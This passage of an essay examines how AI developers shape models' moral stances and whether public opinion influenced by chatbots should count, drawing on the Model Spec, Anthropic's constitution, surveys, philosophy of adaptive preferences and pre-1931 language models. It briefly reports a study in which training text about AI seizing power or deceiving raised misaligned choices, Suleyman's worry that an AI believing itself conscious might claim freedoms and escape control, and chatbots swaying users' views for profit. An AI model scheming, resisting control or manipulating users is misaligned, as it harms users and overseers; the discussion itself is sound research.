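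These results also count against removing all post-2022 text about AI from a model's training. Nearly all the ordinary text in this experiment came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages archived before 2023, so a 2022 cut-off would have changed it very little. The model trained on it still made misaligned choices 45% of the time. Writers had been describing murderous computers for decades before ChatGPT, and the rate fell to 31% only when the text was filtered by subject, which also removed characters such as the computer HAL 9000.

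Even that worked less well than adding good examples. For moral questions about AI, removal also deletes what illustrators, users of AI companions and victims of deepfakes have written from experience, so a developer would do better to keep that writing and add to it.

Adding text also gives the developer a lot of power. A company could use the same method to fill 1% of the training text with stories in which AI companies always make people happier. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any technique for shaping a model's values can instill bad ones.

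### Answers that companies set by hand

Companies specify the stance a model should take on some questions instead of leaving it to the training text. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious, and not to raise the subject unprompted. If a user kept asking, the model was to say that people disagree about whether AI can have experiences. The sample answer to "Are you conscious?" ended by admitting uncertainty and asking what the user thought. The document marked both an unqualified yes and an unqualified no as violations.

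Under a separate rule on attachment, the model could be warm but could not enter into any relationship that undermined a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. If a user confessed romantic feelings, the model could say that these were fine as long as they didn't harm the user's life outside the chat, but it could not declare a special connection in return. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI adds a commitment to encourage offline relationships for users under 18.

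Neither users nor businesses building on the model could switch off the attachment rule. The consciousness rule was a default that the context of a conversation could override. As written, the rules therefore allowed a companion app to use an OpenAI model to play a character that claims to be conscious, but not one that urges the user to give up their friends.

The same document also contained a less obvious stance, an instruction that models be "rationally optimistic" and draw inspiration from how technology has "consistently created more opportunities". A translator who has lost her work to a machine might dispute the word "consistently". An auditor who finds that a model gives optimistic answers about automation should check whether the company asked for them.

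OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company adjusted some defaults and dropped much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But a company can change a default about consciousness without changing its philosophy, so a developer should repeat the audit after each revision.

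Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on giving Claude reasons than on scripting its answers. It says Anthropic is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. It allows Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally, while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support.

### Should a company prescribe the answer?

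If a company sets no rule about consciousness, its model will still answer questions about it from whatever it picked up in training, so the answers won't be neutral and may change with the user's wording. A published rule is at least consistent and open to criticism. OpenAI makes this point about its rules in general, saying that people can tell whether a behaviour is a mistake only if they know what the company intended.

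Diacoumis defends the answer OpenAI chose. He argues that it is not obvious whether AI is or could become conscious. If a model were conscious, training it to deny its experiences would be a serious wrong and would undermine its truthfulness, which he considers important for alignment.

*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) takes the opposite view. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft AI, believes that AI systems are not conscious and that companies must not train them to act as though they were. He fears that a system trained to think it might be conscious would act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that people might not be able to control it.

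The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this fear somewhat by showing that descriptions of AI in training can affect how a model says it would act. But the documents described AI systems seizing power or deceiving people, which is very different from stating that a question is unresolved. Suleyman is also more certain than the typical AI researcher surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, who thought it very unlikely that AI already had experiences but saw a real chance that it would within a decade.

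Suleyman objects to the content of Anthropic's answer, but his alternative would prescribe an answer just as much. A more general objection is that any prescribed answer reaches millions of people at once, which invites the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe. Even an uncertain answer can push opinion in one direction. The typical American in the same survey also thought it very unlikely that AI had experiences, so a chatbot that calls itself "quite uncertain" may make the idea seem more plausible.

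Prescribing a model's answer also makes that answer worthless as evidence about the model. Anthropic says in its constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because the training text, including the constitution itself, influences them.

Under a better rule, the model would report what researchers think and how much they disagree, without presenting the uncertainty as its own. Users could then see whose judgement they were getting, and the answer could change as the research changes.

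The case for a rule on attachment is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. The rule limits what a product may do to its users, and it fits the broad public support for discouraging children's attachment to AI. The rule is harder to justify for adults. A housebound person may reasonably prefer talking to a chatbot over the people available, and a rule that protects the "desire" for human relationships gives the company some say in that choice.

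Neither rule covers how a model should answer a user who asks whether it would be wrong to delete an AI companion. For most moral questions, the 2025 Model Spec told models to set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a side. There is hardly any law and no settled norm on this question, so the model is left with people's views, which they have mostly formed while using chatbots.

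## Deciding whether AI influence disqualifies a view

Suppose a survey finds that 600 of 1,000 people who use AI companions think it would be wrong to delete one, and that 200 of the 600 cite something their companion told them as a reason. A developer that wants its model to reflect public opinion has to decide whether to count those 200 answers. Real people gave them sincerely, so discarding them seems high-handed. But if the reason came from a model, counting them means treating a model's output as public opinion.

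### The argument for discounting influenced views

When people say whether AI companions are acceptable, they are judging a product. If the product helped to form their opinion, and its maker earns more when that opinion is favourable, the opinion is weak evidence that the product is acceptable. This applies even if everything the product told them was true, just as a court bars a defendant from speaking privately to jurors whether or not he would tell the truth.

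The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar argument about governments, which Aytac (2021) examines in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. According to Williams's "critical theory principle", people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the power itself produced the acceptance. A state that indoctrinates its citizens and then points to their support is using its power to justify its power. Aytac considers this an error in reasoning, because the justification is circular.

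Williams was writing about coercion, but the circularity he described doesn't depend on it. It can also arise with companion apps, which adults choose to use. The double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe is circular in the same way.

Aytac also thinks the principle disqualifies too many views. Some people accept their government because its power over others is part of their own social identity. State power helped produce their acceptance, but the state has not dominated them. Similarly, someone may approve of AI because they enjoy belonging to a group of early adopters. AI helped cause that approval, but no company manipulated them.

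The profit motive makes the argument stronger for AI companions than for most software. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), platforms such as Character.AI earn more from longer sessions, more messages and deeper emotional dependence. A company that keeps whichever version of its model users spend the most time with may end up with one that makes them think well of companions, even if nobody there planned to change public morals.

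Some people object to this kind of influence. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to advance a position and influence users, making it one of the most disliked traits in the study. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others expected bias, which they blamed on designers, companies, governments or religious bodies.

### The reply that origins don't settle truth

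The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from, as *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans are wrong because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Likewise, if a chatbot convinces someone that a faked nude picture wrongs the person in it, the view is no worse for having come from a chatbot.

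Views formed without AI have questionable origins too. *Irrelevant Influences* points out that upbringing inevitably guides people's beliefs about God, morality and politics, although the community someone grew up in has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. A rule against views with such causes would disqualify nearly everyone. It would also disqualify many views about AI from before 2022, when people got their ideas about thinking machines largely from novelists and film studios, which had a commercial interest in the stories they told.

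But the smoking example works only because the evidence is independent. If someone believes something only because a chatbot said it, and they find out that the chatbot's statement is worthless, they have no reason left to believe it, though the belief could still be true by luck.

Sometimes the cause of a belief is a reason to accept it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that infer that a belief is likely true from the best explanation of why it exists. If many victims of deepfakes independently say that the experience was degrading, the best explanation is that it was. But if many users say that their chatbot suffers, the best explanation is probably that chatbots produce sentences about suffering, which they could do whether or not they feel anything.

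The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. An influenced view may be true, and a developer should take good arguments for it seriously. But if people hold the view because a model told them to, the developer learns little from how many of them there are.

### How a technology changes the standards people judge it by

The reply is harder to answer when it appeals to history. New technologies have often changed the values people judged them by, and many of those changes seem reasonable in hindsight.

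Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, start from a problem described by the technology scholar David Collingridge: a technology is easy to steer early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but hard to change once its effects are clear. They add that the technology may meanwhile have altered people's moral standards. A developer that judges AI companions by the standards of 2022 may be using ones that people will later have good reason to revise. If it waits for opinion to settle, companions may be too well established to change, and people may be judging them by standards that companions helped to create.

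Kudina and Verbeek criticize two common solutions, arguing that scenarios of future morality are too speculative to rely on and that introducing a technology as a regulated social experiment means giving up on anticipating its effects. They propose studying how people reinterpret their values when they first encounter a technology. They did this using online discussions of Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses Google introduced in 2013.

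Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, return to the case of Google Glass. By promising wearers control over their own data, Google treated privacy as control of information. That promise did not protect the people around them, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date, in a cinema or in a gym locker room. Some called Glass the end of privacy, but they still cared about privacy and worked out what else it meant to them, such as the courtesy of leaving strangers unobserved in public.

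Van de Poel and Kudina build a general account on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools for judging, which people carry over from earlier situations. Value change then happens in steps:

1. A technology creates a situation that feels wrong, though people can't yet say what the problem is.
2. People try their existing values on it and find that these don't quite fit.
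3. They inquire into the problem and reinterpret an old value or, more rarely, arrive at a new one.
4. If many people reach similar results in similar situations, the change spreads beyond the original case.

A reinterpretation can remain local, as it may have done with Glass, or change a value more widely. Early internet enthusiasts valued remembering everything, but then employers began rejecting people over old photographs and criminal sentences served long ago, and in 2014 Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten". Van de Poel and Kudina's example of a new value is sustainability. People had worried about exhausted soil and forests for centuries, but sustainability became a shared concern in the twentieth century, after industry had done damage on a global scale.

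On this account, perhaps a sensible person should have changed their view after 2022. Someone who had never considered whether a company should be allowed to imitate a living artist's style had to think about it once a machine could do so in seconds.

However, in van de Poel and Kudina's account, the technology creates the problem and people do the inquiring. This fits Google Glass, which took no part in the discussion about it. A chatbot can create the problem and also propose the answer, reply to objections and reassure the user that the answer is good. The history of technology therefore gives much more support to counting views that people formed in response to AI's effects than to counting conclusions that AI supplied.

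Van de Poel and Kudina also hold that whether a changed value solves the problem depends largely on the outside world, not just on what people believe. This gives people a chance to correct some mistakes through experience. If a chatbot persuades a user that it can replace all their friends, the user may learn otherwise after a few lonely years. But if a chatbot wrongly persuades a user that it suffers, or that it can't suffer, no comparable experience would correct the mistake. AI influence on views about machine welfare therefore deserves more suspicion than AI influence on views about companionship.

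### Wants trimmed to what is available

AI can also change what people approve of without arguing for anything, by being the only option available. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster illustrates what he calls adaptive preferences with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses these preferences to criticize the utilitarian idea that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm because he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

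Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the idea to politics. Her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves, and she argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. To limit the paternalism in this, she makes it the goal to give people capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and leaves them free not to use them.

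Suppose a retired widower whose friends have moved away thought in 2021 that it was sad to talk to a program for company. Now he talks to one every evening and tells a pollster that AI companions are perfectly acceptable. His answer could mean several things.

The retired man may still want friends and just prefer the companion to an empty house. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that a preference like this isn't adaptive in any interesting sense. His example is a teenager who would most like to compose music, finds that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy, which she had always ranked second. Her ranking hasn't changed. Her preference would be adaptive if she came to believe that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. The same would be true of the retired man's preference if he now said that he wouldn't want friends even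 if they lived next door.

He may also have learned something. Knox and colleagues describe a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the overall evidence mixed, with some studies linking heavy use to more loneliness and less human contact, and others finding less loneliness or no measurable effect. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) makes a distinction that may explain part of the conflict. Companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, especially for people who already have little support. The man could therefore be right that his companion eases his loneliness in the evenings but wrong about how it will affect him over the next five years.

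A pollster can ask a man whether he would still want his AI companion if he had as much human company as he liked. That would separate some of these cases, but a man who has talked himself out of wanting friends will sincerely say yes. Enoch acknowledges that it is very hard to know which description fits a given person, and that the prying needed to find out may be morally wrong.

If the man's wants have adapted, they adapted to his lack of company, and the companion need not have persuaded him of anything. A neutral chatbot might have left him with the same view. His wants may not be a mistake, either. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues, against the usual view, that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. Enoch is stricter and holds that adaptive preferences are not autonomous when injustice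 has shaped them. If the man is alone because he was bereaved, that is bad luck rather than injustice, but his town may have treated him unjustly if it closed its only day centre.

A developer should give his approval a good deal of weight when deciding whether to make companions available to people like him, because taking away his best option without giving him a better one would only make things worse. But his approval is very weak evidence that a companion is as good as a friend. A council that used his contentment to justify closing the day centre would repeat the mistake about the fox.

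### Four tests for an influenced view

A change of opinion doesn't by itself show whether anything went wrong. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, makes this point about training AI on human feedback. Developers should follow legitimate changes and may want to ignore illegitimate ones, but they need to know how a change came about to tell which it is. The arguments above suggest four things to ask:

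1. Did the person learn something true?
2. Could they have noticed the influence and resisted it?
3. Would they still endorse the view after learning what caused it?
4. Did whoever influenced them gain from it?

People fail to notice most of what shapes them, so the question about noticing needs care. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) proposes a narrower idea, covert influence, which works only while it stays hidden. His example is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Once they learn about the adverts, they must either find another reason to want it or disown the craving. A good argument in an unlabelled AI-written article is different, because it can still persuade readers who learn that AI wrote it.

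Researchers could check whether a chatbot's warmth is covert in this sense by repeating the four-week British trial of warm and cold models and telling half of the participants that the researchers had adjusted the warmth. If, in that half, users of the warm and cold models no longer differed in their belief in AI consciousness, the influence had depended on participants not knowing about the adjustment.

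Endorsement alone is not enough. Colburn takes a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that shows why. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband sometimes doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she were free of such disobedient feelings. She endorses her obedience, but she does so by standards that came from the same upbringing. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for three years may likewise have acquired both a view and the standards by which they endorse it from the companion.

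The answer may also depend on when someone asks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Yet some users who sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A developer that asked them for a rating at the time would have recorded an endorsement.

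Whether someone gains from a view is the weakest test of whether the view is right. Dentists profit when patients believe they should have their teeth checked, and that belief is correct. But people who profit from a view have a reason to exert the influence again, so a developer should check for their influence first.

### The tests applied to three people

The first person is an illustrator who lost her commissions to an image generator and now thinks replacing illustrators with AI is wrong. The second is a user whose chatbot told him that it suffers, and who now thinks deleting it would be wrong. The third has read dozens of articles about AI art without knowing that a model wrote them, and now thinks it is acceptable for companies to train on artists' work without asking.

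| Test | Illustrator | User of the chatbot | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something true | Yes, about the harm | No | Depends on the articles |
| Could notice and resist | Yes | Partly | The arguments, but not their source |
| Would endorse after learning the cause | Almost certainly | Some would | If the arguments hold up |
| Influencer gained | No | Often | Hard to tell |

The illustrator passes easily. She knows what happened to her income and why, and AI companies gain nothing from her anger. She has learned more about the harm than about any benefits, such as cheaper books for schools, and she has a financial interest in restricting AI. Those are reasons to hear from other people too, but not to discount her view.

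The chatbot's user does badly because his only evidence is the chatbot's own statement. Peters (2026) reports in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. The user might have found this out. Replika's makers advertise a companion that "cares", but say in their help section that it isn't sentient. Peters argues that these mixed messages deepen attachment and raise revenue, although they could also lead users to demand limits on what AI companies do.

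Before discounting this user's view, a developer should find out what he means by calling the chatbot conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind such a claim. They include playing along, as people do with cartoon characters, and treating the chatbot as conscious out of caution without believing that it is. If the user says that nobody knows whether it can suffer and that he would rather not take the risk, his reason doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him. That view should count, even if the chatbot prompted him to think about it.

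The reader is the hardest to classify. He could weigh the arguments, but he could not take the source into account because he didn't know what it was. Whoever ran the website may have wanted only advertising revenue, not to change his opinion of copyright, and an AI company might benefit without having done anything. He could also have learned fifty facts and still be badly misled if the articles left out every fact on the artists' side. To apply the learning test to him, a developer has to check what the articles omitted as well as what they got right.

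### When the tests disagree

The retired man may have learned that an AI companion makes his evenings easier, even though its maker profits from his learning it. The truth of what he learned should count for more than the profit, because he would have the same reason for his view if the company were a charity. Truth should also count for more than concealment, because if the reader learned an accurate fact from an article that hid its origin, he could learn it again from a source that was open about its origin, and ignoring it would achieve nothing.

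Cases where learning and endorsement conflict are more difficult. Suppose the chatbot's user accepts that its statements are no evidence of suffering but still says that deleting it would be wrong. If he can give no other reason, a developer might suspect that his view comes from attachment. But many ordinary moral convictions also rest on feelings that people can't fully explain, and no fact will settle whether loyalty to a thing that may feel nothing is foolish. The developer should use the learning test to judge the factual part of a view. Once the facts are agreed, the developer has little to go on except what the person endorses after reflection, preferably away from the conversation.

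In the example of the 1,000 companion users, survey interviewers could tell the 200 who cited their companion that training shapes what it says about its feelings, and that researchers don't regard these statements as evidence of feelings. If 120 of them kept their view for other reasons, support would be 520 in 1,000, or 52%, and the developer should publish that beside the original 60%. The interviewers would have to treat the other side the same way. Some of the 400 who see nothing wrong with deletion may think so because a chatbot told them it was only software, and a company that trained its model to say this has influenced them just as much. Some people may also change their answer because an interviewer seemed to expect it, so a randomly chosen group should hear an unrelated fact instead.

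### What people who reject the tests would do

Someone might reject all four tests because asking the public, besides gathering evidence, gives people a say they are owed in how companies build the systems they live with. Elections count the votes of people who believed a misleading advert, and few people would trust a government to decide which voters had been misled. An AI company that applied the tests would often discount the answers of lonely or heavy users, who have the most at stake, and it would be choosing which opinions of its own product to count.

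On this view, the developer should count every sincere human answer and try to prevent influence before it happens. It could stop its models from volunteering claims about their own feelings, label what they write, and keep them from arguing about questions in which it has an interest. This would respect users more than sorting their opinions afterwards. But it would not undo past influence, and for some years the polls would still contain answers that models had supplied. Publishing both figures, as in the deletion survey, lets readers who hold this view use the full count.

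Others will think the tests are too lenient, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. One alternative is to ignore public opinion on these questions and have the model set out the arguments, but then the company would choose the arguments. Another is to count only the views of people who have hardly used AI, but most of them have never had to decide whether to delete an AI companion. Relying on them would be like deciding whether Google Glass invaded people's privacy by asking only people who had never sat across from someone wearing it.

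## Extending older moral principles to new questions

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of deciding whose opinions to count by starting from older principles. In 2021 few people had a view on AI companions or image generators, but most already believed that a sexual picture needs the consent of the person in it, that people deserve credit for their work, and that it is wrong to deceive people or to make an animal suffer for no good reason. People did not learn these principles from AI, so if the principles also cover the new cases, the developer can reach an answer that AI had little part in shaping.

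Extending a principle takes four steps:

1. State the principle in a form that people accepted before 2022, and find evidence that they did, such as laws, surveys or customs.
2. Work out what made the older cases wrong.
3. Check whether the new case shares that feature. This usually requires facts about the technology, some of them recent.
4. Look for other principles that bear on the case, and for exceptions that people already made.

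The method works best if people judge new technology by general principles rather than reacting to each product separately. Some evidence suggests that they do.

### Five qualities that predict what people accept

For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) recruited a sample of 600 Americans through Prolific, matched to the population by sex, age and politics. They kept 589 after removing people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or looked like bots. The survey covered 80 uses of AI, from planning a party to launching nuclear weapons, and 20 ways of treating an AI, such as thanking it or deleting it. Each person saw 12 of these 100 items, so about 70 people judged each one.

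For each item, participants ticked which of five qualities they thought applied: it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the item was from 1 to 7. The researchers chose the five qualities from 12 candidates because they best predicted acceptability in a pilot with 120 people.

They combined the qualities in a weighted sum. For the 20 treatments of AI, it was:

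acceptability = 6.44 − 2.01 × risky + 0.26 × beneficial − 2.73 × dishonest − 2.74 × unnatural − 0.81 × less accountable

In the formula, the value for each quality is the share of people who ticked it. One item described deleting an AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed". Of those who judged it, 15% ticked "risky", 17% "beneficial", 14% "dishonest", 54% "unnatural" and 15% "less accountable". The formula gives an average rating of 4.2. The actual average was 4.75, slightly on the acceptable side of the neutral point of 4. Another item described a company that feeds an AI false data to bias its results, which 95% called dishonest. The formula gives 1.56 for this item, and the actual average was 1.50.

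In the study's main result, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability across the 100 items. To calculate this, the researchers fitted a formula to 99 items, used it to predict the remaining one, and repeated this for every item. The squared errors of the predictions added up to 8.6% of what they would have been if the researchers had guessed the overall average every time. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6% of the variance, so people's judgements also depended on something beyond weighing harms against gains.

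People may, however, tick "risky" or "unnatural" simply because they dislike something, in which case the qualities partly repeat the verdict they are supposed to explain. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found an item acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and gave both groups' ticks equal weight. The qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance, slightly below the 50% target the researchers had set for their main test. But this check also removes the legitimate connection between seeing a real danger and objecting to it, so the true strength of the relationship probably lies between 46.6% and the unadjusted figure.

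### Why the result says less about individuals

Averaging 70 ratings cancels out most of the differences between people. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the items, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance. A formula that predicted every item's average perfectly would therefore still leave most of the variation in individual ratings unexplained. An average of 4.75 for deletion could mean that most people mildly accept it, or that many see nothing wrong with it and a sizeable minority are appalled.

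People can also agree about an AI system's qualities and still reach different verdicts. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether AI systems such as an AI lawyer, schoolteacher or nutrition adviser should be developed, and why. People who rejected a system were more likely to appeal to a rule, for example that the work needs a human being. Others weighed drawbacks against benefits. Two parents might agree that an AI teacher would be cheap, patient and somewhat risky, yet one might believe that children should have a human teacher whatever the savings. A weighted sum can't properly represent that parent's view, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any objection.

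### Old principles, recent perceptions

People objected to dishonesty long before ChatGPT, but the survey participants' judgments about which uses of AI are dishonest date from after its release. The same is true of the other four qualities and the weights in the formula. The study therefore has no baseline from before 2022.

AI influence could change people's verdict on a use of AI without changing their principles. Of the people who judged a romantic relationship with a text or voice AI, 91% called it unnatural, and they rated its acceptability 2.11 on average. In the formula for personal uses, unnaturalness has a weight of −1.59. If the share calling such relationships unnatural fell to 41%, predicted acceptability would rise by about 0.8 points, even if people objected to unnatural things as much as before.

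People with more experience of a particular use of AI tended to see it as more beneficial and less risky, dishonest or unnatural. In the journal version of the study, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) describe this as a mechanism of attitude change. But they surveyed each person only once, so people who already saw a use as natural may have been quicker to try it.

A developer that wants to apply older principles to a new product should look at older cases that people called dishonest, identify what they had in common, and check the product for it, rather than ask people whether the product "feels dishonest".

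### Deepfakes

The survey contains no deepfake item. The researchers removed items about moral problems that exist with or without AI, such as general deception, but those are the easiest cases for the method.

By 2022 most American states had laws against sharing real intimate pictures of people without their consent. One reason for these laws is that such pictures expose something private, which doesn't apply to a faked nude because the software made up the body. Another is that sharing the pictures makes someone a sexual spectacle against their will. Sharing a fake does this too, so the principle of consent extends to fakes.

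The principle of honesty covers a different set of cases, and people already made exceptions to both:

| Case | Consent? | Deceives viewers? | Verdict from older principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked nude of a classmate, labelled as fake | No | No | Wrong, because she didn't agree to it |
| Forged confession by a president, posted as real | No | Yes | Wrong, because it deceives |
| Film that recreates an actor who agreed and was paid | Yes | No | Acceptable |
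| Obvious video caricature of a president | No | No | Acceptable, as cartoons of politicians were |

The first and last cases have the same entries in the middle columns, but the fourth step leads to opposite verdicts. People had long accepted that mocking politicians doesn't require their consent, but had made no such exception for sexual pictures of private individuals. A developer that required consent without allowing for this exception would ban the caricature as well.

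Large majorities in current polls also reject sexual deepfakes, so older principles and present opinion give a developer the same answer. This agreement makes the answer more trustworthy, because AI influence on recent opinion can't explain why a principle from before 2022 supports it.

### Machine welfare

In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that our treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. Most people now accept some version of this principle, but it is hard to apply to AI systems because nobody knows whether they can suffer.

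People could judge whether animals suffer by comparing nervous systems, watching for behaviour such as guarding a wound, and reasoning from shared ancestry. A language model has no body to injure and shares no ancestors with us, and it learned to write about pain from people who had felt it, so its statements about pain may not show that it feels any. Like the surveys, the principle therefore supports only the conditional conclusion that cruelty to an AI is wrong if the AI can suffer.

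Knowing that a companion could suffer would not settle whether deleting it is wrong, either. If deletion is instant, it may cause no suffering at all. Many people condemn cruelty to farm animals but accept killing them painlessly, and they would need a separate principle about ending a life to object to deletion. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern in how Americans judged the treatment of AI:

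| Treatment of an AI | Average acceptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |
| Shutting down an organisation's AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 |
| Deleting a companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 |
| Constantly insulting a voice assistant | 2.82 |
| Deceiving an AI about its intended use during development | 2.44 |
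| Giving an AI false training data to make it biased | 1.50 |

The researchers first called it a paradox that people are polite to AI systems yet accept shutting them down. In the journal version, Eriksson and colleagues argue that people consistently judge the human's action. On this view, people see deceit and coercion as bad behaviour whoever the target is, and shutting a system down as a legitimate use of control. That is plausible, though biased training data also harms the people who later rely on the system, which could by itself explain why it received the lowest rating. The general public may also be somewhat less accepting of deletion, since Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI than a national sample did in the AIMS survey.

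An older argument about character doesn't depend on whether AI models can suffer. Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it hardens people towards one another. Hawking (2026), in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, takes a related view of a website that claims to put three models through a virtual torture chamber. He denies that the models feel anything, but still thinks badly of anyone who does this. Kant's argument applies to AI only if cruelty to software makes people crueler to each other, which researchers can at least test. Even then, it gives people a reason not to abuse a chatbot, but no reason to keep one they no longer want.

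### Asking a model that has read only old text

Researchers could extend old principles to new questions by putting those questions to a language model trained only on old text. Unlike an archive, such a model can answer questions that its sources never addressed. The best-known candidate is talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Malwarebytes' *Researchers built a chatbot that only knows the world before 1931* (2026) reports that David Duvenaud, one of its makers, suggested such a model could help examine how people of the time might have interpreted laws or events.

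Someone would first have to explain the question in terms that make sense in 1930. The Decoder reported that the model talkie predicts that 2026 will be a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. To get a moral judgement on AI companions from it, a researcher would have to describe "a machine that converses by letter and begs not to be broken up", or perhaps "a machine that prints sentences in reply to other sentences". Only the first description invites pity, so much of the answer would come from the researcher's choice of words.

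In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ran the first substantial experiment with talkie on moral questions, none of which concerned AI. They randomly assigned 240 people in Britain and the United States to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, and asked them to predict how that model would complete sentences, including one about a married woman taking a paying job when her husband can support the household. The two models gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions.

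The experiment measured changes in its participants' views. Before the conversations, both groups tended to think that people a century ago cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. Those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of the past from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating fell from 5.54 to 5.39. Talkie's users were not significantly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to say that they had reconsidered their own values. The experiment therefore shows that such a model can change how people see history, but not that it reports old opinions correctly.

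The researchers compared talkie's answers with the oldest available polls. The answers matched the polls on five of the eight questions taken from early Gallup surveys, but random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls were also conducted a few years to several decades after talkie's training text was written, so some mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion.

Talkie's answers could also be unreliable. It took "for a woman to end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth until the researchers reworded the phrase. When asked repeatedly about euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, it gave conflicting answers on each.

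#### Inherited prejudice

Talkie's answer to a question about interracial marriage was that it is "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Levine and colleagues warn that the model can produce offensive output because it reflects the culture of its training texts. A developer can't ignore such answers and keep the rest, because the texts that contain a principle of care also contain ideas about who deserves it, and machine welfare is a question about who deserves care. To separate the principle from the prejudice, the developer would have to use its own present-day judgement.

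Old text also represents some people of its time much better than others. Yakura and colleagues point out that literate and well-connected people wrote most of what survives. They regard the model as an extension of that record rather than a sample of what people in 1930 believed. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* was trained on a narrower set of text, nearly 98% of which came from books in Harvard's library collections.

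#### Checking the answers

Talkie's answers about AI companions can't be checked against opinions from 1930, because no one had given any. Researchers can at least check whether later text has leaked into the model. Some has, since talkie can produce some facts about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Leaked facts are easy to recognise because they have dates, but *A Language Model from 1913* warns that leaked social values are much harder to detect.

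Talkie's training in conversation causes a more direct problem, because it exposed the model to the influence of present-day chatbots, which matters most for questions about AI. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score talkie's replies, then trained it further on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour in ways that don't belong to the period. An earlier, smaller version talked in lists after conversational training. The researchers hope eventually to use models trained on old text to score the replies instead.

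A cut-off of 2021 would suit these questions far better than one of 1930, since text from 2021 covers deepfakes, Replika and modern views on race. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on old Polish text, describes two existing series with recent cut-offs, one of twelve English models with cut-offs from 2011 to 2022 and another with yearly cut-offs from 1999 to 2024. Researchers built both for forecasting, where the training data must not include the events being predicted. The twelve English models are only about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so they are unlikely to reason well about an unfamiliar moral case. Larger models would be worth building. Researchers could compare how models with cut-offs of 2021 and 2024 answer the same question, although machine-written text in the later training data could explain part of any difference.

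For now, models trained on old text are more useful for raising objections that modern readers overlook than for deciding what a model should say. One participant who had talked to talkie wondered which of today's beliefs future generations will find shocking.

### When principles conflict

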